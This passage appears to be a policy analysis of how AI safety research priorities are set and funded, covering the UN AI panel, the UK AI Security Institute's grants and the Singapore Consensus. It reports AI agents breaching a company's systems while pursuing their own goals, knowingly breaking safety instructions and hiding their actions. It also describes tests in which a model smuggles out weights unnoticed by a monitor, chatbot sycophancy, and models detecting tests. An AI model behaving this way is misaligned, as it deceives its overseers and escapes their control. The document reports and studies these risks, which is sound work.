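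Some of these problems are easy to fix. The Umeå group proposed that the panel publish its method for choosing priorities, make minority opinions visible, require public declarations of interest and use pooled funding. Virginia Dignum, a member of the group, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she wants it to succeed despite her criticisms.

### "Perceive, learn and act"

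The UN panel defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems.

He traces the change through earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD wrote that AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design them to work with varying autonomy. In 2023 it dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the idea that someone designs the system. The UN panel removed it again and did not mention objectives.

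Salvaggio thinks the panel's wording affects what governments will do. The panel wrote that chatbots had "developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened the habit by training their chatbots on people's ratings of the answers, and then released them anyway. He expects an official who reads the panel's version to look for ways to restrain chatbots, and would rather the official ask who chose the training method and who profited from it. He contrasts the panel with the climate scientists who state every year that human activity causes global warming.

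The objection is a fair criticism of the definition, and the panel could easily add the people it left out, but it is too harsh on the report as a whole. The report has a section on the handful of companies that control frontier AI, and it says the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions", a line Salvaggio himself praises.

Returning to the 2019 definition would also have a drawback. If AI systems by definition pursue objectives that humans set, it is awkward to describe a system that pursues something its developers never intended. Companies can be responsible for an outcome they did not want, as a chemical firm is responsible for an accidental leak. A good definition would mention the developers without implying that their systems always behave as intended.

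### A brief on one incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, the UN scientific panel had mentioned the environment, child safety and governance as possible subjects for its briefs, but its first brief, published on 21 September, was about this incident.

According to the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. More seriously, it found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Bengio said researchers had long warned that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it could together lead to loss of control. All three conditions had now come together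 in a real system. People stopped the incident, but the panel did not think this proved that they could reliably control such agents. It also did not predict a severe loss of control.

Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written in the Safety Report that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. The two assessments differ partly because the Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, and partly because they define loss of control differently. In the Safety Report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The UN panel used the term for cases where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that people managed to halt could therefore meet the UN definition but not the Safety Report's. A funder who missed this difference might overestimate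 how much the scientists had changed their minds.

The brief also shows how quickly a standing panel can work. The members already had a mandate and a secretariat, so they could respond within weeks or months, much faster than the Academies' biology committee. But Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version.

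Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The brief was unflattering to OpenAI, so the ties do not seem to have softened it. But outsiders cannot judge how much the ties matter unless the panel publishes its members' interests and the terms of its funding.

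### Who appoints and who approves

Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line, although scientists remain responsible for the evidence.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses people | Governments nominate advisers, but not the writers | Secretary-General proposes members, General Assembly appoints them | Governments appoint the leadership |
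| Who approves the text | The chair and the writers | The panel | Governments approve the summary |
| How often it reports | Full reports in 2025 and 2026 | Every year, plus briefs | Every six or seven years |
| What it covers | Eight emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks in seven domains, except military uses | Climate change |

Neither AI review could work on the climate panel's timetable, because much of its text would be out of date long before governments approved it. Oweke also reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The two AI reviews avoid those delays and give governments less opportunity to weaken inconvenient sentences.

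The Safety Report and the UN panel lose some political weight, however. A government that has approved a sentence about a risk will find it harder to deny the risk later. Campaigners who want more research on AI control can quote either one to a minister, but they can't say that the minister's government agreed with it.

### Reviews of research that already exists

Both groups are asked to summarise existing research. Oweke points out that industry pays for much AI research, which tilts it toward commercial uses and away from effects on society. A summary of that research will tend to have the same tilt, however independent its authors are. The lists of evidence gaps are the main way to correct this, because there the authors can describe studies that nobody has done.

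The two groups have no direct way to get those studies funded. The General Assembly's resolution encouraged UN agencies to take account of the panel's work when they help countries build AI capacity, including through research, but expected them to do this within their existing resources. The panel did point to one new source of money, a Global Fund on AI that Guterres had proposed. It mentioned the fund as a way to help countries pool data, computing power and talent, so the money would go mainly to building AI. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argued that even the fund would deepen the concentration of power that the panel had warned about.

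A funder could still adopt one of the gaps and cite the review in a call for proposals. The citation would be only modest evidence of influence, since funders often cite prominent reports to support something they already planned. It is also early to look for an effect on budgets, since the 2026 Safety Report is ten months old and the UN panel's report is five. The most direct way for these reviews to affect research funding is probably through Britain's AI Security Institute, which supplies most of the Safety Report's secretariat and awards its own grants.

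## The UK's AI institute and the Singapore Consensus: from priorities to grants

Britain's AI Security Institute reviews the evidence on AI risk and funds research, as well as testing new models and advising ministers. It can turn a gap on its list into a call for proposals, whereas the officials who listed Britain's nanotechnology priorities in 2005 had to hope that somebody else would fund them. But if the institute decides that a risk is outside its remit, that risk may lose its reviewer and its funder at once.

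### Bletchley and its critics

The institute began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November the government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

Officials focused the summit on the risks that people would misuse or lose control of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. About 150 people attended, mostly ministers, company executives and academics, along with representatives of a few civil society groups. China took part, although some British politicians objected.

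More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individual experts signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity. They complained that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it was preoccupied with remote dangers. They were concerned about people fired by an algorithm or wrongly refused a loan by an automated system. The governments at the summit mentioned fairness, bias and privacy in their declaration, but they warned of catastrophic harm only from frontier models.

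The critics were right that the affected people should have been invited to a meeting that would influence the institute's priorities. The government could answer that Britain already had regulators for employment and lending, while hardly anyone in government could test a frontier model. That is a good reason to create a specialist institute, but a weaker reason to leave those people out of the meeting.

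### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

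McKeon (2025) reported that the rebranded AI Security Institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, but his own department's press release called the change a "reset" (DSIT, 2025).

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told reporters he was "deeply concerned". In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It argued that frontier models have cyber weaknesses, so using them in defence could threaten national security.

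Kyle may have been nearly right about the existing work. The institute had closed applications for its first grants the previous November, and none of the 20 project titles it later announced mentions bias or discrimination. The new remit probably mattered more for later research, because it gave people who wanted to study biased models less reason to approach the institute.

The AI Security Institute dropped particular subjects but kept some work on present harms. In 2026 it still had a societal resilience team, whose concerns included chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that were undermining learning in schools.

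### What the institute chose to study

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives three considerations for choosing subjects. A risk should be capable of causing severe and widespread harm or threatening national security, and the most advanced AI should make it particularly worse. The institute also prefers problems that a government-backed body is best placed to solve. It settled on six areas of risk:

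- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning research abilities that could also help someone make a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that escape human control
- societal resilience, meaning how well society copes as AI spreads
- human influence, meaning AI that manipulates or deceives people

The institute's criteria explain why bias is not on the list. A recruitment program that slightly favours men can harm many people without causing a disaster, and it need not be very advanced. The institute could reasonably leave that problem to others, but its absence from the list does not mean the harm is small.

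For each area, the institute tries to turn a broad fear into something its staff can measure. To study whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, they broke the task into smaller abilities and built 50 tests. In one, the system has to do a legitimate job while smuggling out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without another AI model noticing. They also built more than 80 automated tests of cyber abilities. Because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could do, they bring in experts to probe further.

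The institute leaves its work on dual-use science out of the published agenda, and it acknowledges that it cannot publish all its methods and objectives. Secrecy makes sense for research on biological weapons, but it stops outsiders from checking for gaps in the institute's work or proposing to fill them.

### The systemic safety grants

Michelle Donelan, then the responsible minister, announced the first grant programme at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported maximum funding of £8.5 million. The AI Security Institute wanted to understand the broader risks of using AI across society, beyond what any single model can do, according to its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*.

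The AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications. According to its *Strengthening AI resilience*, two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel judged those on merit and likely impact, and the institute chose 20. Unlike EPSRC's nanotechnology grants twenty years earlier, this competition was only for safety research.

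Many of the projects would have appealed to the people who signed the Bletchley letter. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London studied what workplaces need to counter AI risks, and Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham planned ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them. Other teams worked on privacy in smart glasses and similar devices, on AI in judges' decisions, and on fake content during emergencies. Several teams examined whether AI agents might start to compete or collude without anyone intending it.

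Each grant was worth up to £200,000, so the 20 projects cost at most £4 million, less than half the announced sum. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* called this round a first phase. By mid-2025 the institute's grants page listed these projects but no further phase.

### The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, a few weeks after the renaming. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on four security challenges, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Applicants from any country could also propose other topics, and those who passed the first stage worked with an institute researcher to improve their plans. Applicants had to show that the research "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Few funders ask for this directly, though applicants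 have an incentive to claim it even when it is untrue.

The Alignment Project is much larger. Alignment research tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control, especially as they become more capable. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* reported initial funding of more than £15 million. In the earlier *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the institute's specialists said they believed no known technique would remain reliable once AI passed human-level general ability. They planned to sketch the argument that a system is safe, find the gaps in it, and turn those gaps into precise problems that people in established fields could solve.

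That approach seems to have attracted people from outside AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and by then new partners had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 a project. The number of applications suggests that a shortage of willing researchers, which had been a problem in British nanotoxicology, was not a serious obstacle here.

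The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received funding to study the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new way of training models. Developers usually can't predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. With the new method, the solutions should follow a known probability distribution, which might let people steer training towards safer results.

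A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system that checks hypotheses instead of pursuing goals. The institute also supplies most of the secretariat for Bengio's Safety Report. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and nothing suggests that he received special treatment. But the same few people repeatedly review the evidence, advise on priorities and receive grants, which makes outside scrutiny more important.

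OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. The institute tests models from some of these companies, so it now depends on them for both access and research money. The companies did not necessarily choose the projects, but a researcher who wanted to study whether companies should build such systems at all might doubt that this was the right place to apply.

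In February 2026 the AI Security Institute expected to open another round that summer. By August it was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. Researchers who had begun preparing a bid would have lost several months' work. A set-aside like the one for ethical research on the genome would have prevented this interruption.

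### Which risks got the money

In October 2026 the government announced much larger sums. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included an additional £120 million for the institute to spend on testing, research and technical standards across its whole remit. The table shows what else the government announced for each of the six risks on the agenda. It leaves out the Challenge Fund, which could support work on any of them.

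| Risk on the agenda | Outside research grants | Other money announced in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems | Alignment Project: £27 million, 60 projects | – |
| Societal resilience | Systemic safety grants: up to £4 million, 20 projects | £10 million a year on AI and jobs |
| Human influence | Two of the systemic projects | – |
| Cyber misuse | A few of the systemic projects | £130 million for two cyber defence programmes |
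| Dual-use science | – | £165 million for biosecurity |
| Criminal misuse | – | – |

Loss of control received most of the grant money, while biology and cyberattacks received most of the new public money. Criminal misuse had no programme of its own, even though Kyle had named fraud and child sexual abuse when he explained the institute's new name. The institute does study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

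Most of the October money will not pay for research into what AI might do wrong. Of the £165 million, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, rather than cash. The cyber programmes will likewise use AI to find and fix weaknesses. These are sensible defences against AI-enabled attacks, but a laboratory could do all this work without learning whether a new model makes such attacks easier.

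*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported a headline figure of more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms" together. The four security items come to £415 million, and only the institute's £120 million is mainly for studying the risks of AI systems. As with US nanotechnology, the headline figure is a poor guide to spending on safety-relevant research.

### The Singapore meeting of 2025

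Britain's institute chose its priorities largely by itself, whereas Singapore's government invited more than 100 people to agree on a list for everyone. They met on 26 April 2025, and Singapore's digital and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, provided part of the writing team. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) appeared two weeks later.

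A planning committee of eight academics drafted the Singapore Consensus. They included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion. Tegmark and colleagues named the participants, who came from 11 countries, but their account of the process does not explain how the organisers chose them.

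The participant list includes staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, officials from the British, Japanese, Korean and French institutes, and researchers from several Chinese laboratories. Groups that worry about extreme risks, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, were well represented. No trade unions, consumer groups or US federal agencies were represented. The organisers' main achievement was getting Chinese and American specialists to endorse one document when their governments agreed on little about AI.

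The Singapore Consensus sorts research into three areas. Suppose a company fears that its chatbot could help someone make a poison. Under *risk assessment*, researchers measure how much help it gives. Under *development*, they change how the company builds it, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Under *control*, they monitor the chatbot after release and intervene when someone misuses it.

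The Singapore Consensus focuses on technical research to make AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful, mainly for general-purpose AI. It excludes policy research, and its organisers tried to include only points of "broad consensus". It highlights "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that rivals could share without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

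Requiring consensus made the document acceptable in Beijing and San Francisco, but probably excluded some ideas that only a minority supported. The Singapore Consensus also does not rank its topics, so a funder with £10 million still has to decide whether to spend it on interpreting models or monitoring them.

### What changed in 2026

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. That July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth area, where in 2025 it had been a subsection of control. According to the paper, misuse and malfunctions had become common enough to show that prevention alone was failing, so researchers also needed to study how society can monitor, withstand and respond to them.

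The new edition is much more concrete about current harm. Its priorities include "nudification" tools and other sexual abuse material, cyberattacks, and chatbots that reinforce vulnerable users' harmful beliefs. Most of the change comes from evidence from the intervening year. The edition reported, for instance, that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. It also gave more attention to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because these were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

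The 2026 edition also strengthens the work on loss of control. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, and companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests. The edition therefore calls for research on checking whether the supervising systems are trustworthy, and on measuring how far companies have automated AI research.

Some topics are less prominent in the 2026 edition, which no longer has a separate section on measurement science, although it still discusses the quality of tests. In 2025 the introduction to risk assessment named misinformation, privacy and effects on labour. The 2026 summary for policymakers has seven subject areas, including child safety and mental health, but none specifically for jobs, privacy or bias. The section on agents in the economy covers their reliability and security, but not the people they might replace.

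The steering committee grew from eight to 14, and all the original members stayed. The new members included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI companies), an official from the Singapore regulator, and two more scientists from Chinese institutions. This time, more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The Forum's presence may help companies adopt the advice. It may also be one reason for the new companion report on managing AI agents. Companies badly wanted that subject settled because doubts about agents were slowing sales, and the report says openly that industry needed such a report.

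The 2026 edition also recommends non-agentic AI, meaning systems that do not pursue goals, as safer guardrails for AI agents. LawZero works on this idea, Bengio sits on the steering committee, and Sam Ramadori of LawZero was a contributor. The idea may well be good, but a reader can't tell how many of the other participants would have listed it unprompted.

Casper and Mindermann wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that for child safety the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt standards. More research money would do little to remove that obstacle. Such admissions are rare in other reviews. Casper and Mindermann's decision to exclude policy research fits poorly with theirs, because why companies don't use methods that work is largely a policy question.

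### Two exercises that governments did not convene

A survey can rank research priorities when a consensus does not. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divided technical safety research into 105 areas and asked specialists to score them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to take part in *Expert Survey*, and 53 replied.

Respondents answered two questions about each area they knew, on a scale of 1 to 5. The first was whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

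| Research area | Importance | Progress for $10 million | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

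The order of these five means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, so one lower rating could have moved it down the table. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, so that result is the best supported. The broader pattern is more reliable. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities, and respondents generally favoured practical work over theory.

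Multiplying the scores for importance and progress also affected the result. An area that scores 5 for importance and 3 for progress gets 15, while one that scores 4 on both gets 16. Long, expensive work therefore scores poorly. Eight areas rated highly important fell short on progress, including parts of security engineering and research into how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues listed these separately for funders with more money and patience. The harm threshold also excludes a lot, since a tool that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants will seldom reach 100 deaths or $10 billion in harm. They deliberately left out research on social and institutional factors.

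The choice of respondents probably made the results more optimistic, because specialists are unlikely to rate their own field as a poor investment. Most invitations went to researchers whose papers O'Brien and colleagues had used as examples of each area, and respondents rated only areas they knew. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area that was both important and ready for investment.

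The Columbia Convening focused instead on how to make openly available AI models safe. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024, after six weeks of preparation. According to the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the participants found too few tests in languages other than English and too few ways for the communities most affected by AI to take part. They wanted better content filters, shared safety tools, stronger safeguards for agents, a broader definition of harm, and a say for the public in setting that definition.

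| Exercise | People | How a subject got in | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | More than 100, from 11 countries | Broad agreement on technical research | Assessing, building and controlling general-purpose AI |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | More than 100, from 13 countries | The same | The same, plus coping with misuse and accidents |
| Expert survey, 2025 | 53 technical specialists | High scores for reducing severe harm cheaply | Tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring agents |
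| Columbia Convening, 2024 | More than 45 people interested in open AI | Solutions that working groups thought practical | Present harms, public participation, open tools |

All of these exercises gave AI agents a prominent place, which is some evidence that the priority does not depend on who takes part. They differ most over who should define harm. The survey set a number of deaths in advance, while the Columbia participants thought that communities should help decide. When a government chooses the experts for a review, it has usually settled who defines harm before the writing starts.

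The UK institute's choices do not closely follow any of these lists. Its tests of cyber abilities and dangerous autonomy match the survey well, but the Alignment Project funded a good deal of theoretical work, which the survey's respondents ranked lower. The institute may have been willing to wait longer than two years for results.

### Was the money new, and would it have come anyway?

The timing suggests that the reviews did not lead to the British funding. The government funded the original taskforce more than a year before Bengio's team published its interim report in May 2024. Donelan announced the systemic grants that same month, too soon for the report to have prompted them. The UK institute also influenced the Singapore review, because the committee's sources for its 2025 list included the institute's priorities for the Challenge Fund, which had opened seven weeks before the meeting.

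It is harder to tell whether the reviews influenced the Alignment Project. The project began after the Safety Report's first full edition and the first Singapore Consensus, both of which covered loss of control. But the institute's alignment team had already written its plan, and would probably have sought money without either review. The reviews may have made it easier to recruit partners, since the Canadian and Australian institutes and several companies could see that the subject had wide scientific support.

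Some of the £27 million was probably redirected to AI safety, since two public partners, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, could have spent their contributions on other science. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund would presumably have spent its share on AI safety anyway. Companies might have used theirs for in-house safety work, from which outsiders would have learned less. The institute's announcement gives a figure only for OpenAI, so readers can't tell from it how much of the total was public or how much would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

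Despite those doubts, the British programme compares well. Its £27 million exceeds the roughly $20 million that the US National Science Foundation and its donors offered for safe machine learning in 2023, and it went from launch to awards in about seven months. The most likely explanation is that Britain had a body with its own staff, a mandate from ministers and permission to spend. The reviews gave that body arguments it could use, but in nanotechnology, arguments had achieved little when nobody had a budget to act on them.

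Events may explain the 2026 money better than either. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced plans for serious incidents involving AI agents and said that ministers would consider covering loss of control in a new cyber security law. It came three weeks after the UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident and less than two weeks before the Treasury's announcement. Cyberattacks were also in the news, so ministers had plenty of reasons to act, and the available dates don't show how much of the influence came from the scientists and how much from the headlines.

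On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute's scientists, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. They also stressed that they were highly uncertain. The letter came after the Budget, so it doesn't explain the £120 million, but it could still affect how the institute divides that money between its own staff and outside researchers, which the Treasury had left open.
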